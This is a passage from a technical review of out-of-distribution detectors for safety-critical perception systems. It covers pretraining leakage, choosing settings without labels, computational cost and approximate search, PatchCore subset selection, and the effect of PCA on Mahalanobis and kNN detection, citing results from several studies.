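Self-supervised encoders also discard information. If training treats a bright and a dark copy of one picture as equivalent, the encoder learns to ignore brightness, and a night frame may look like a day frame. This is a fault only if the pedestrian detector works poorly at night. Current features do not ignore such changes reliably. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes as ID, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, because the detectors tended to flag these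 pictures too.

Distances computed on the full feature vector do have one advantage over output scores, because they can respond to feature changes that don't affect the outputs. The logits are a matrix W times the feature vector, so any change v with Wv = 0 leaves every logit the same. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions in which an input can be unusual without changing the outputs.

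### Unfamiliar classes in the pretraining data

Many of the strongest encoders first train on a large general dataset, often ImageNet-21K. Its roughly 21,000 classes include those used to build SSB-hard, so an encoder may already have learned to recognise objects that are meant to be unfamiliar in the test. This problem is known as pretraining leakage.

In Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 experiments, Tiny ImageNet is one of the six OOD sets, and five of the eight encoders were pretrained on ImageNet. With Mahalanobis++, those five have an average FPR95 of 28%, while the other three, all smaller ResNet-type networks, average 72%. The encoders also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

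In their ImageNet experiments, ten networks appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With pretraining, the average FPR95 falls from 43% to 28% for Mahalanobis++ and from 62% to 42% for kNN distance. Better features in general could explain this as easily as leakage. SSB-hard remains the hardest of the five OOD sets for all three pretrained networks whose results Müller and Hein list by set, with an FPR95 between 47% and 63%, so having seen its classes did not make them easy to detect. On NINCO, whose images did not come from an ImageNet-21K selection, seven of the ten pairs improve by an average of 18 points, compared with 14 points over all five sets. But ImageNet-21K is so broad that it probably covers some of NINCO's objects too.

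The leakage remains even when a model is trained without labels. DINOv2's training images include ImageNet-21K, so it was also trained on images of the kinds of object in SSB-hard.

Broad pretraining still helps a detector in a car, because many unexpected objects on a road, such as a deer or a sofa, are common in photographs. But a detector that flags deer and sofas as unfamiliar in a test may do so because its encoder has seen thousands of each, and it may do worse on a new kind of vehicle introduced after the pretraining images were collected. To measure that, engineers need OOD examples that they know the encoder has never seen, and they cannot check this when the encoder's training data is unpublished.

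## Whether the number of settings stays small in practice

Hodge and colleagues count "few hyper-parameters" among the strengths of unsupervised learning, while *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists "complex hyperparameter tuning" among the weaknesses of existing unsupervised detectors. Both can be right, because a detector may have only one or two settings and engineers may still have no good way to choose them.

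### Counting the settings

The table covers the five detectors described earlier and two more, COPOD and ECOD, which have no settings. The last column shows whether changing the units of one feature, say from metres to centimetres, can change which inputs look most unusual. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built many versions of each of eight detectors to measure how much settings matter.

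| Detector | Settings | Versions built by Ma and colleagues | Affected by units |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | k; whether to use the k-th distance, or the mean or median of the first k | 36 | Yes |
| LOF | Number of neighbours; distance measure | 36 | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | None, or a shrinkage weight | None | Not without shrinkage |
| Isolation forest | Number of trees; subsample size; share of features per tree | 81 | No |
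| One-class SVM | ν; kernel; kernel width γ | 36 | Yes |
| COPOD and ECOD | None | None | No |

By this count the York claim holds, since no detector has more than three settings. But two or three settings already allow many versions, and the count leaves out settings that were not varied. The 81 isolation forests differ in their trees and features but all use the same subsample size, and the 36 SVMs differ in ν and kernel but all use the same γ.

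### Detectors without settings

ECOD scores each feature separately. For feature j of a new input x, let Lⱼ be the share of training values at or below the input's value, and Rⱼ the share at or above it. The detector computes two sums over all features:

left = −Σ ln Lⱼ and right = −Σ ln Rⱼ

A third sum uses Lⱼ for features whose distribution has a longer left tail and Rⱼ for the rest. The score is the largest of the three sums. A value that only 1% of training values reach adds 4.6 to the right sum and a median value adds 0.7, so an assessor can see which features caused an alarm. COPOD, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, also combines tail probabilities feature by feature.

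Li and colleagues report that ECOD ranked first among 12 detectors on 30 datasets, with an AUROC 2% above the runner-up's. They also report that ECOD can process a million inputs with 10,000 features each in two hours on a laptop. ECOD is therefore an exception to the claim that unsupervised methods scale badly.

In exchange, ECOD treats the features as independent, which its inventors call a strong assumption. In the earlier radar and camera example, the ordinary object was close and looked tall, at (2, 2), and the strange one was close but looked short, at (2, −2). If both features are normally distributed, each value lies in a tail that holds 2.3% of the data and can add 3.8 to a sum. The ordinary object gets 3.8 twice in the right sum, so it scores 7.6. The strange object gets 3.8 once in the left sum and once in the right, so it scores 3.8, or 7.6 if the third sum uses both relevant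 tails. ECOD therefore scores the strange object no higher than the ordinary one, although the Mahalanobis distance separated the two clearly.

ECOD also limits how much one feature can add to the score. A value beyond all the training values would have a tail share of zero and an infinite score, so the software has to count the new input as part of the sample. With 50,000 training examples, one feature can then add at most about 10.8. With 100 independent features, each of the left and right sums averages 100 on ID data, with a standard deviation of 10. An overheated brake that affects only one feature could therefore raise the sum by only about one standard deviation.

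### Choices outside the usual count

For most detectors, engineers also have to choose how to scale the features. Suppose a detector compares objects by height and distance from the car, and the nearest training example is a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 30 m away. With both features in metres, a traffic cone 0.5 m tall and 30 m away differs from this example by 1.2, while another pedestrian of the same height, 35 m away, differs by 5, so the detector rates the cone as more familiar. If the engineers divide the distances by 10 m and the heights by 0.1 m, to reflect how much each varies in the training data, the cone differs by 12 and the pedestrian by 0.5.

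Zimek (2016), in the talk *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, expects scaling to affect results considerably and notes that researchers rarely discuss it. The talk presents a large study he published that year with Guilherme Campos and others. They prepared datasets with and without scaling, with and without duplicates, and with three treatments of categorical features. These choices and repeated random sampling turned 23 datasets into about 1,000 variants.

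A kNN detector on encoder features involves even more choices. Besides k, engineers choose the distance measure, the scaling, the encoder, the layer from which to take the features, the threshold and, if they reduce the features, how many dimensions to keep. The usual count includes only k, but some of the other six can matter a great deal, as Sun and colleagues found for scaling and Rainey and colleagues found for the encoder's random starting weights.

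### Nothing to tune against

A bad choice of setting can go unnoticed in an OOD detector, even if the detector has only one setting. Developers can manage twenty settings in a classifier because a bad choice lowers accuracy on labelled validation images, and they can then correct it.

Suppose 30 of 50,000 training frames show dirt on the lens, and a new dirty frame arrives. With k = 10, the tenth-closest training frame is also dirty, so the score is low and the detector accepts the frame. With k = 50, the fiftieth-closest frame must be clean, so the score is higher and the detector may raise an alarm. Engineers can set the threshold so that either version accepts 95% of held-out ID frames. Fewer than one in a thousand of those frames are dirty, so the ID data give almost no reason to prefer one value of k to the other.

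k sets how many similar training examples an input needs to count as familiar. Whether 30 dirty frames are enough depends on how well the pedestrian detector works on dirty frames, which the distances do not measure.

Outlier detection in its original form is even harder, because the training data contain the outliers. Finding the outliers requires a model of normal data, but fitting that model requires knowing which points are outliers. Olteanu and colleagues describe this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Engineers building an OOD detector avoid it if they have a clean ID training set, but they still lack a representative sample of OOD inputs to compare settings with.

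### How much the choice matters

Zimek presents a study that tested 12 detectors based on nearest neighbours, with every k from 1 to 100, in more than 1.3 million experiments. The effect of k on performance varied between detectors and datasets. On Wilt, a dataset in which the outliers are diseased trees, AUROC ranged from roughly 30% to 80% across the detectors and values of k. Even with the best k for each dataset, which nobody could pick without labels, kNN distance and LOF did not differ significantly in performance.

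*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets, ten of which consist of encoder features for images or text. It used the default settings from each detector's original paper and found that no detector was statistically better than the others. ECOD was one of the 14, so this larger test did not confirm a clear lead for it, although two of its inventors also worked on *ADBench*. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) follows the *ADBench* protocol to compare a new detector with 13 older ones.

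Despite this result, detectors can perform very differently on a given problem. With 14 detectors there are 91 pairs to compare, so the statistical test has to be strict, and an overall ranking hides differences on single datasets. Ma and colleagues report average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of outliers in the data for a random one. On the musk dataset, isolation forests averaged 0.99 and LOF 0.13. On the letter dataset, isolation forests averaged 0.09 and LOF 0.36. The user must also choose the type of detector, and on these datasets that choice made more difference than many settings do.

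Han and colleagues also replaced the real anomalies with artificial ones of four known types:

- LOF did best on local anomalies, which follow the pattern of the normal data but with a larger spread.
- kNN distance did best on global anomalies, which they scattered evenly over slightly more than the range of the data.
- kNN distance also did best on dependency anomalies, in which the features lose their usual relation to one another.
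- The one-class SVM did best on anomalies that form clusters of their own, where LOF did poorly.

On the first three types, the best unsupervised detector beat most methods trained on labelled anomalies. Knowing what kind of OOD input to expect can therefore partly replace tuning. A hazard analysis might provide this knowledge, for instance by identifying a sensor fault that would break the relation between radar and camera data.

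Labels helped more on the original datasets, which have mixed anomalies. Most semi-supervised methods outperformed the best unsupervised detector once they had labels for 1% of the anomalies in the training data. Collecting even a few real OOD examples may therefore help engineers more than choosing k carefully.

### Choosing a detector without labels

Ma and colleagues tested whether a program could pick a good detector using unlabelled data. They ran all 297 versions on 39 datasets, used seven families of selection strategies to choose among the versions, and used the labels only to grade the choices.

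One family of strategies favours detectors whose scores fall into two well-separated groups. It did no better than random choice, even though the researchers gave it the true number of outliers in each dataset. They point out that a detector that assigned 0 or 1 at random would also have perfectly separated groups. IREOS, a more demanding strategy, trains a classifier for each data point to measure how easily that point can be separated from the rest, then favours detectors that give high scores to the separable points. It took more than 16 days to run on the largest dataset, which had about 50,000 points.

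Strategies based on agreement among detectors did better. ModelCentrality picks the detector whose ranking of the data is, on average, most similar to the others' rankings. HITS, which Jon Kleinberg invented to rank web pages, alternates between weighting data points and weighting detectors. A data point gets more weight if high-weight detectors rank it as unusual, and a detector gets more weight if it ranks high-weight points as unusual.

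| Way of choosing | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice among all 297 versions | 70.4 |
| Well-separated scores (best variants) | 69.0 |
| IREOS | 73.0 |
| ModelCentrality (three variants) | 76.7 to 77.1 |
| HITS, most trusted detector | 76.2 |
| HITS, combined ranking of all detectors | 78.5 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 76.3 |

An isolation forest with random settings did about as well as the agreement strategies, which first have to run hundreds of detectors. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the strategies would be useful in practice. Better selection could still help a lot, because the isolation forest was only about as good as the 102nd best version on each dataset. Relying on agreement is also a safety risk, since it favours the majority even when most detectors miss the same kind of input.

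Later work tries to learn from past labeled datasets, which Ma and colleagues recommend. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) applies automatic selection to neural-network detectors. In 2024, Yuchen Shen, Haomin Wen and Leman Akoglu introduced FoMo-0D, a network pretrained on artificial datasets that can judge inputs from a new dataset without further training or tuning. Users no longer have to choose settings, but the result depends on the artificial data the developers chose, and an assessor can no longer recompute the score by hand.

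### Defaults and averages

The York claim can also be defended on the grounds that engineers can often leave the settings alone, and these results support that defence. The isolation forest did well without tuning. Having few settings is most valuable when there are no labels to tune them with. In *ADBench*, two neural-network detectors, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than simpler ones at their default settings, and Han and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' many hyperparameters, which are hard to tune without labels.

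Averaging over several settings also reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. For example, a kNN detector can average the distances for k = 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Combining different types of detector takes more care, because an LOF score of 5 and a kNN distance of 5 mean different things. Ma and colleagues combined rankings instead of scores. Their best combined ranking beat the isolation forest by about two points of AUROC, but the difference in average precision was not significant.

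This reply is most convincing for tables of measurements, which make up most of these datasets. Many of the datasets are small, and their training data contain unlabelled outliers, unlike a clean in-distribution set. Averaging over k also cannot correct a fault that every version of the detector shares, such as an encoder that ignores dirt on the lens.

### What a safety argument has to record

Hodge and colleagues write that assurance involves examining how developers chose the model type and derived its parameters, and that the assurance argument relies on justified design decisions. For a detector, these decisions include every choice that affects the score or the threshold, even if nobody calls it a hyperparameter.

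| Choice | Possible justification | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Type of detector | Hazard analysis, OOD tests | Expected kinds of OOD input, and kinds the detector handles badly |
| k and similar settings | OOD tests | All values tried, with the worst result as well as the best |
| Scaling and distance measure | Knowledge of the sensors, OOD tests | Units and scaling constants |
| Encoder and layer | OOD tests on several training runs | Exact weights, training data and variation between runs |
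| Reduced dimension | OOD tests | Method of reduction and number of dimensions kept |
| Threshold | Held-out ID data | Target false-alarm rate, and the size and origin of the sample |

Engineers who use OOD examples to choose a setting need different examples to test the detector. If 36 versions are equally good and each measured detection rate has an independent random error of about two percentage points, the version with the highest measured rate will appear about four points better than it is.

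A sensitivity test can make some choices easier to defend. Engineers vary k over a plausible range, reset the threshold each time and repeat the OOD tests. If the detector meets its requirement for every k from 10 to 200, the exact value needs little justification. If it passes only at k = 50, the safety case depends on a number that the engineers may have chosen only because it passed.

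## How cost grows with the amount of data

Hodge and colleagues complain that these detectors scale poorly to large datasets as well as to high-dimensional ones. A bigger training set usually helps a detector recognise familiar inputs. But the detector may then become too large for the memory of a car's computer, or too slow to produce a score before the car reaches a pedestrian. How serious these problems are depends mainly on whether the detector still needs its training vectors after fitting.

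### Fitting, queries and memory

The table shows how computing requirements grow with the number of training vectors N and their dimension m, leaving out constant factors. The isolation forest has t trees, each grown from n vectors, and ν is the setting of the one-class SVM.

| Detector | Fitting | One query | Memory after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | None, apart from storing the vectors | Nm | Nm |
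| LOF | N²m | Nm | Nm |
| One-class SVM | N²m or more | Between νNm and Nm | Between νNm and Nm |
| Mahalanobis distance | Nm² + m³ | m² | m² |
| Isolation forest | tn log n | t log n | tn |

A kNN query compares the new input with all N stored vectors across m features. LOF does the same search for a query, but it also needs the neighbours of every training vector, so fitting compares all pairs. The SVM's kernel also compares pairs of training vectors, and the solver may go through them many times. After training, a query needs one kernel value for each of the vectors with non-zero weight, which number at least νN.

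For the Mahalanobis distance, each training vector of dimension m contributes m × m products to the covariance matrix, and inverting the matrix takes about m³ steps. A query then multiplies one vector by the inverse, so query time does not depend on the number of training vectors. In an isolation forest, a tree built on n vectors is roughly log n splits deep. The dimension does not affect the number of steps because each split reads a single feature.

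### The ImageNet case

Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50 encoder to turn each of ImageNet-1K's roughly 1.28 million training images into a vector of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the stored vectors take up 10.5 GB. One exact kNN query needs about 2.6 billion multiply-adds. The encoder needs about 4 billion to process an image, so the search adds roughly two-thirds to the arithmetic. Memory use increases far more, because the stored vectors take up about a hundred times as much space as the encoder's weights.

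Fitting LOF to the same vectors would take as much arithmetic as 640,000 kNN queries. A full table of kernel values for the SVM would have 1.6 trillion entries and take up 6.6 TB, so a solver has to compute parts of it as needed. With ν = 0.05, the SVM would keep at least 64,000 vectors, or about half a gigabyte.

A Mahalanobis detector stores about 4.2 million covariance entries, or 17 MB, whether it is fitted to a million images or a billion. An isolation forest is even smaller. Weka's *IsolationForest* builds 100 trees by default, each from 256 vectors, so it uses at most 25,600 training vectors, or 2% of ImageNet. A typical input goes through about ten splits per tree, or about 1,000 comparisons in total.

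When there are many features, that efficiency means a fault that shows up in only one of them would often go unexamined. If each split picks one of 2,048 features at random, about 60% of inputs will pass through all 1,000 of their splits without any split testing a given feature.

Measured times do not always follow the formulas. With the ordinary ImageNet encoder, Sun and colleagues report an average of 7.0 ms per image for the largest class probability, 10.3 ms for kNN distance and 35.8 ms for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is probably slowest because there are 1,000 class means, and multiplying by the full matrix once for each class takes 4.2 billion multiply-adds, more than the kNN search. Transforming the features first so that the shared covariance matrix becomes the identity reduces the total to about 6 million, because each class then needs only an ordinary distance.

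### Indexes and approximate search

A tree index is designed to avoid comparing the input with every stored vector. It groups nearby vectors into boxes of perhaps a hundred each, and the search skips any box that is farther from the input than the nearest neighbours found so far. In two or three dimensions, the search has to check only a few boxes.

*A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Weber, Schek and Blott, 1998) analyses why this fails with more features. A million vectors at a hundred per box make 10,000 boxes, which takes only 14 halvings. With 100 features uniform between 0 and 1, each box therefore covers half the range of 14 features and the whole range of the other 86. Every point in the space is then within ½√14, or about 1.9, of every box. The nearest neighbour of a typical input is about 3 away, so the search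 can't rule out any box and has to read them all.

The advantage disappears well before that. Weber and colleagues assumed that reading a disk from start to finish is five times as fast per block as reading scattered blocks, so an index has to skip at least 80% of the blocks to beat a full scan. For a million uniformly distributed vectors, trees with rectangular boxes skip too few blocks above about 18 dimensions. Above 610 dimensions, no method that groups vectors into convex regions can skip enough. In a test on more than 50,000 real images, described by up to 45 features, two tree indexes became slower than a full scan at around ten features.

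The factor of five applies to the disks of the time, and the proofs assume independent, uniform features. Weber and colleagues conjecture that for other data the intrinsic dimension takes the place of m, which would help an index on encoder features. But OOD inputs lie far from all the training data, so the search can exclude fewer boxes and is slowest on the inputs the detector is meant to find.

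They proposed a faster full scan using the VA-file, which stores a rough copy of each vector with four to eight bits per feature. Scanning these copies gives a lower and an upper limit on every distance, and the program reads the full vector only when these limits don't settle whether it is among the nearest. Among 500,000 vectors with 50 features, it had to read 20 in full to find the ten nearest. The answer is exact, but the scan time still grows with N.

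Approximate search gives up exactness to save time and memory. A common version, IVFPQ, groups the stored vectors into clusters and searches only the few closest to the input. It also cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a short codebook. With 64 pieces and one byte for each, an ImageNet vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 64, and the whole set fits into 82 MB. Sun and colleagues point out that such methods can search billions of images in milliseconds, although they used exact search in their own tests.

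If a search skips some of the stored vectors, the k-th smallest distance it finds is either correct or too large. At an unchanged threshold, this causes extra false alarms but no extra missed OOD inputs. Engineers would then probably raise the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back down, and some OOD inputs would fall below it and be missed. The codebook's errors are less predictable because it can make distances too short as well as too long.

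### Random subsets and chosen subsets

Discarding most of the training vectors is often simpler. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 vectors, and lowered k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. With the contrastive encoder, average FPR95 rose by 0.7 points, to 39.2%, and AUROC fell by 0.4 points. With the ordinary encoder, FPR95 improved slightly, to 54.3%. The average time fell to 7.0 ms, the same as without a search. The four OOD sets contained scenes, textures and fine-grained nature photographs, so the loss on a near-OOD set such as SSB-hard could be larger.

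The loss is small because k/N stays the same, so in both cases the score estimates the radius of the ball around the input that holds the nearest 0.1% of the training data. The relative error in that share is about 32% with ten neighbours and 3% with a thousand. But if the data have intrinsic dimension d, the share grows as the radius to the power d, so the relative error in the radius is about d times smaller. With ten neighbours and d = 10, it is about 3%.

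Keeping only a random 1% of the training images harms a detector with k = 1 much more than one with k = 1,000. With k = 1, a single similar training image is enough for the detector to accept an input, and the subset would omit that image 99 times out of 100. With k = 1,000, a group of fewer than 1,000 similar images was not enough even in the full dataset, so removing most of the group changes little.

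PatchCore, a method for finding defects in factory products, uses a carefully chosen subset of its stored features because it relies on single nearest neighbours. It stores features for small patches of defect-free images and scores a new image by its most unusual patch (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*). A product with 200 to 300 training images yields about 200,000 patch vectors, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026).

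PatchCore starts with one stored vector and repeatedly adds the vector farthest from all those chosen so far. Suppose it can keep three of the five one-number vectors 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Starting from 0, it picks 10 and then 3, so every discarded value is within 1 of a kept one. A random choice of three would leave out 10 in 40% of cases, and a new input at 10 would then look strange.

The choice also comes with a guarantee that, if every discarded vector lies within ε of a kept one, the distance from any input to its nearest stored vector grows by at most ε. An engineer can compute ε after the selection and quote it in a safety case. *LUMIN* (2026) notes that random selection has no such bound, but it needs no distances and can work in one pass over the data.

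On MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of product, PatchCore had an AUROC of 99.1% with all its vectors and 99.0% with a chosen 1% of them. The time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds, and the encoder probably accounts for most of the remaining time. Random subsets of the same size did worse. IVFPQ on the full set reached 98.0%, more than twice the error of exact search on that set, and was still slower than exact search on the chosen 1%. Roth and colleagues also found that the tests used less than 30% of the vectors in the full set, so most of them were redundant.

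Selecting the subset itself takes a lot of computation. *LUMIN* puts this computation at order N², since the selection compares all pairs of patches. A program can save work by storing only each vector's distance to the nearest chosen one, but if the subset is always 1% of the data, the computation still grows with N². Roth and colleagues speed up the selection with random projection, which reduces the number of dimensions in each vector before the comparison.

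Picking the farthest vector first also tends to select bad training data. If the training images include a defective item, its patches are far from everything else and enter the subset early, so PatchCore will then accept similar defects. The subset is also a poor fit for a detector with a large k. Dense regions are thinned out much more than sparse ones, so the k-th distance no longer reflects how common an input is.

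### Masking and swamping

The isolation forest is unusual in that a small sample can improve it. In *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) explain that subsampling keeps time and memory low and reduces two effects called masking and swamping.

Masking occurs when anomalies in the training data are so numerous that they hide one another. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 training frames show a dirty lens, and that three cuts separate them from the clean frames. A tree grown from all 50,000 frames needs about 13 more cuts to isolate one dirty frame from the others, and the forest's score formula gives 0.59 for the total of 16 cuts. A sample of 256 frames contains about five dirty ones, so isolating one takes only two or three cuts after the first three, and its score is 0.69. An average frame scores 0.5 in both cases, so the smaller sample roughly doubles the margin between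 a dirty frame and an average one.

Swamping occurs when ordinary points lie so close to an anomaly that cuts rarely fall between them. Suppose brightness follows a normal distribution and one faulty training frame lies five standard deviations above the mean. Among 50,000 ordinary frames, the brightest is about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a random cut on brightness isolates the faulty frame 9% of the time. With only 256 ordinary frames, the brightest is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance rises to 28%.

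More training data therefore harms the forest only if the sample for each tree also grows. Both effects require anomalies in the training set, so they matter less for an OOD detector trained on clean ID data.

### Run time as safety evidence

A safety case must include evidence that the alarm comes in time. This depends on the detector's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware for any permitted input. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report run times and even fewer consider the worst case. They add that researchers evaluate most algorithms on small or medium-sized datasets, while autonomous systems collect large amounts of sensor data and may have little computing power.

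Published times can understate the delay when images are scored one at a time. The kNN search of Sun and colleagues added 3.3 ms per image on average. Reading all 10.5 GB of stored vectors for each image would have required 3.2 TB per second, more than a single graphics card could manage at the time. The test probably scored images in batches, so that one pass over the vectors served many images. A car has to score each frame as it arrives. If its memory delivers 50 GB per second, one pass takes 210 ms, during which the car travels about four metres at 70 km/h. Reading a 1% subset would take about 2 ms.

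An exact scan and the Mahalanobis distance both do the same work for every input, so their worst-case time stays close to the average if no other program is using the hardware. In an isolation forest with 256 vectors per tree, no path can be longer than 255 splits, so 100 trees need at most 25,500 comparisons. In the worst case, a tree index has to open every box, which takes longer than a plain scan because of the extra bookkeeping.

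With approximate search, the guarantee depends on when the search stops. Suppose the index divides the ImageNet vectors into 1,000 clusters and searches the ten closest. It searches 12,800 vectors on average, but 100,000 if those ten clusters hold 10,000 each. Engineers can cap the number of vectors, which limits the search time but not how many true neighbours it misses. If they let the search continue until it has certainly found them all, in the worst case it scans every vector.

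A conformal threshold still bounds the false-alarm rate if the held-out inputs go through the same index. Engineers still have to measure how often the detector misses OOD inputs with the index in place. They have to repeat the measurement whenever they rebuild the index, because clustering usually starts from random points and new clusters can change the scores.

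## Whether reducing the dimension improves detection

A shorter feature vector reduces the storage and computation a detector needs. It could also make detection more accurate, because a smaller covariance matrix is easier to estimate and removing irrelevant features removes their noise. In the tests described below, the effect of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard reduction method, ranged from a gain of 45 AUROC points to a loss of four. The largest gains come mostly from repairing a fault that can be fixed in other ways, so they are weak evidence about the effect of dimension itself.

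### Principal components and the covariance matrix

PCA finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Let yⱼ be an input's deviation from the mean along direction j, and λⱼ the variance of the training data in that direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a simple sum:

d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₘ²/λₘ

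Keeping only the first q principal components drops the terms with the smallest variances. Dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in estimating it, so dropping these terms avoids that problem, but it also discards any signal in those directions.

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, tried this on a neural network that outlines the liver in magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, which helps doctors plan radiotherapy. The network's internal output for one scan has 768 channels on a grid of 8 by 4 by 4 cells, or 98,304 features, and there were only 337 training scans. The researchers called a scan OOD if the Dice coefficient between the network's outline and the correct one (twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes) was below 95%, so the test measures how well a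 detector predicts the network's failures. Of the 27 test scans, which came from a cancer centre in Texas, 13 were ID and 14 were OOD.

With all the features, the mean Mahalanobis distance was about 1,203 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for the ID test scans and 1.52 billion for the OOD ones. The 337 training scans span at most 336 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 97,968 should be zero. Rounding errors probably made it tiny instead. Any new scan, ID or OOD, deviates a little in those directions, and dividing by such small variances makes its distance more than a million times that of a typical training scan. The means of the two test groups differ by 0.05 billion, but the standard deviation within each group is about 0.9 billion, so the AUROC was 51%, about the same as chance.

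After PCA with two components, AUROC rose to 90%. Of the 13 ID scans, 12 lay within one standard deviation of the training mean, and the other contained a motion artefact. Ten of the 14 OOD scans lay outside that range. The network had performed better on the four OOD scans the detector missed, with an average overlap of 88% against 79% for the rest.

The researchers also tried three other ways of shortening the vector:

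- Average pooling replaces neighbouring cells of the grid with their mean. The best version reached 76%.
- UMAP links each training scan to its nearest neighbours and arranges the scans in a few dimensions so that linked scans stay close together. It averaged 79% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of five points, because the arrangement starts from random choices.
- t-SNE also tries to keep neighbours together and averaged 82%. The standard version has no rule for placing a new point, so people have to fit it again with the new scan included, which makes it unsuitable for a live alarm.

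Pooling may have done worst because it left too many features. Its best version averaged blocks of three cells in each direction, which left 768 × 3 = 2,304 features. That is almost seven times the number of training scans, so the covariance matrix still has no inverse.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 ID and 14 OOD scans. With a sample this small, an AUROC of 90% has a standard error of about six points. The researchers also tried eight numbers of components and reported the best result on the test scans, so the reported AUROC is somewhat too high. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 51% and 90%, but the ranking of the four methods is much less certain.

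### The follow-up on four networks

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the test on the same network and three others. Two outline livers in a larger set of MRI scans, and one works on computed tomography (CT). They also tested the kNN distance, which needs no covariance matrix. Each row of the table uses the number of components, kind of pooling and k that gave the best AUROC on the test scans.

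| AUROC (%) | First MRI network | Second MRI network | Third MRI network | CT network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scans, ID / OOD | 13 / 14 | 345 / 7 | 3 / 349 | 226 / 22 |
| Mahalanobis, unreduced | 48 | 53 | 69 | 41 |
| Mahalanobis, PCA | 93 | 85 | 96 | 56 |
| Mahalanobis, UMAP | 77 | 68 | 82 | 68 |
| Mahalanobis, pooling | 82 | 64 | 85 | 59 |
| kNN, unreduced | 87 | 76 | 96 | 52 |
| kNN, PCA | 90 | 84 | 97 | 55 |
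| kNN, UMAP | 83 | 78 | 96 | 65 |
| kNN, pooling | 94 | 87 | 98 | 54 |

The kNN rows help separate the causes. On the first network, PCA raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 45 points. Switching to kNN distance, which uses no covariance matrix, raised it by 39 points with all 98,304 features. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding a covariance matrix that 337 scans cannot determine, and any method that avoids the matrix can get it. Reducing the features for kNN added a further three points with PCA and seven with pooling on the first network, and eight and eleven on the second. These smaller gains cannot come from avoiding the covariance matrix, so they are better evidence that reduction removes noise.

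The result is also evidence against the idea that distances are useless in high dimensions, since the test used 98,304 features, far more than any other test described here. But the best k for the first network was 256, the largest value tried, out of 337 training scans. At that setting, the score measures how far a scan lies from most of the training set and depends little on close matches.

On the CT scans, no reduction worked well, although this network had 2,840 training scans. The best result, 68% with UMAP, was below the 72% that Woodland and colleagues got from the network's own output probabilities. The second column depends on seven OOD scans and the third on three ID scans, so a single unusual patient could move them by many points. For the first network, 256 components worked best this time, but their advantage over the earlier paper's two components amounts to about five of the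 182 pairs. Woodland and colleagues recommend choosing the method and its settings on separate validation scans.

Reducing the dimension clearly saved time for the Mahalanobis distance. Scoring the 27 scans took 2.6 hours with all the features, mostly to invert a 75.5 GB matrix, and less than three seconds after PCA. The kNN distance took less than a second even without reduction, but it requires the hospital to keep a feature vector for every training patient, which Woodland and colleagues list as a privacy concern.

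### Photographs with plenty of training data

Lakkapragada and colleagues applied PCA to the features of the OpenOOD networks, where training images far outnumber features. They tested kNN distance, Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean. They kept 128 components except on ImageNet-1K, where they kept 1,024 for kNN, 512 for Mahalanobis and 2,048 for relative Mahalanobis.

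| Change in AUROC after PCA (points), near-OOD / far-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.1 / −0.2 | 0.0 / −0.2 | −2.3 / −4.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +1.5 / +0.2 | +15.0 / +11.0 | +11.6 / +7.8 | −1.7 / −3.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.0 / +0.3 | 0.0 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.6 | +0.1 / +0.7 |

The two large gains look like the liver result but need a different explanation. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images for 512 features, so estimation error should reduce the separation between ID and OOD scores by only about 0.5%. A likelier cause is that new ID images vary slightly differently from the training images. The network has fitted the training images closely but classifies only 77% of new ID images correctly. New ID features may vary more in directions where the training features hardly vary, and dividing by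 the small training variance then gives them high scores. PCA removes this noise by dropping those directions.

The relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of the same noise without reducing the dimension. In a direction where the class means hardly differ, the variance within classes is nearly the same as the overall variance, so the two distances contain nearly the same term, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. With all 512 features, the relative distance has a near-OOD AUROC of 80.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance after PCA. Applying PCA to the relative distance as well hardly improves detection.

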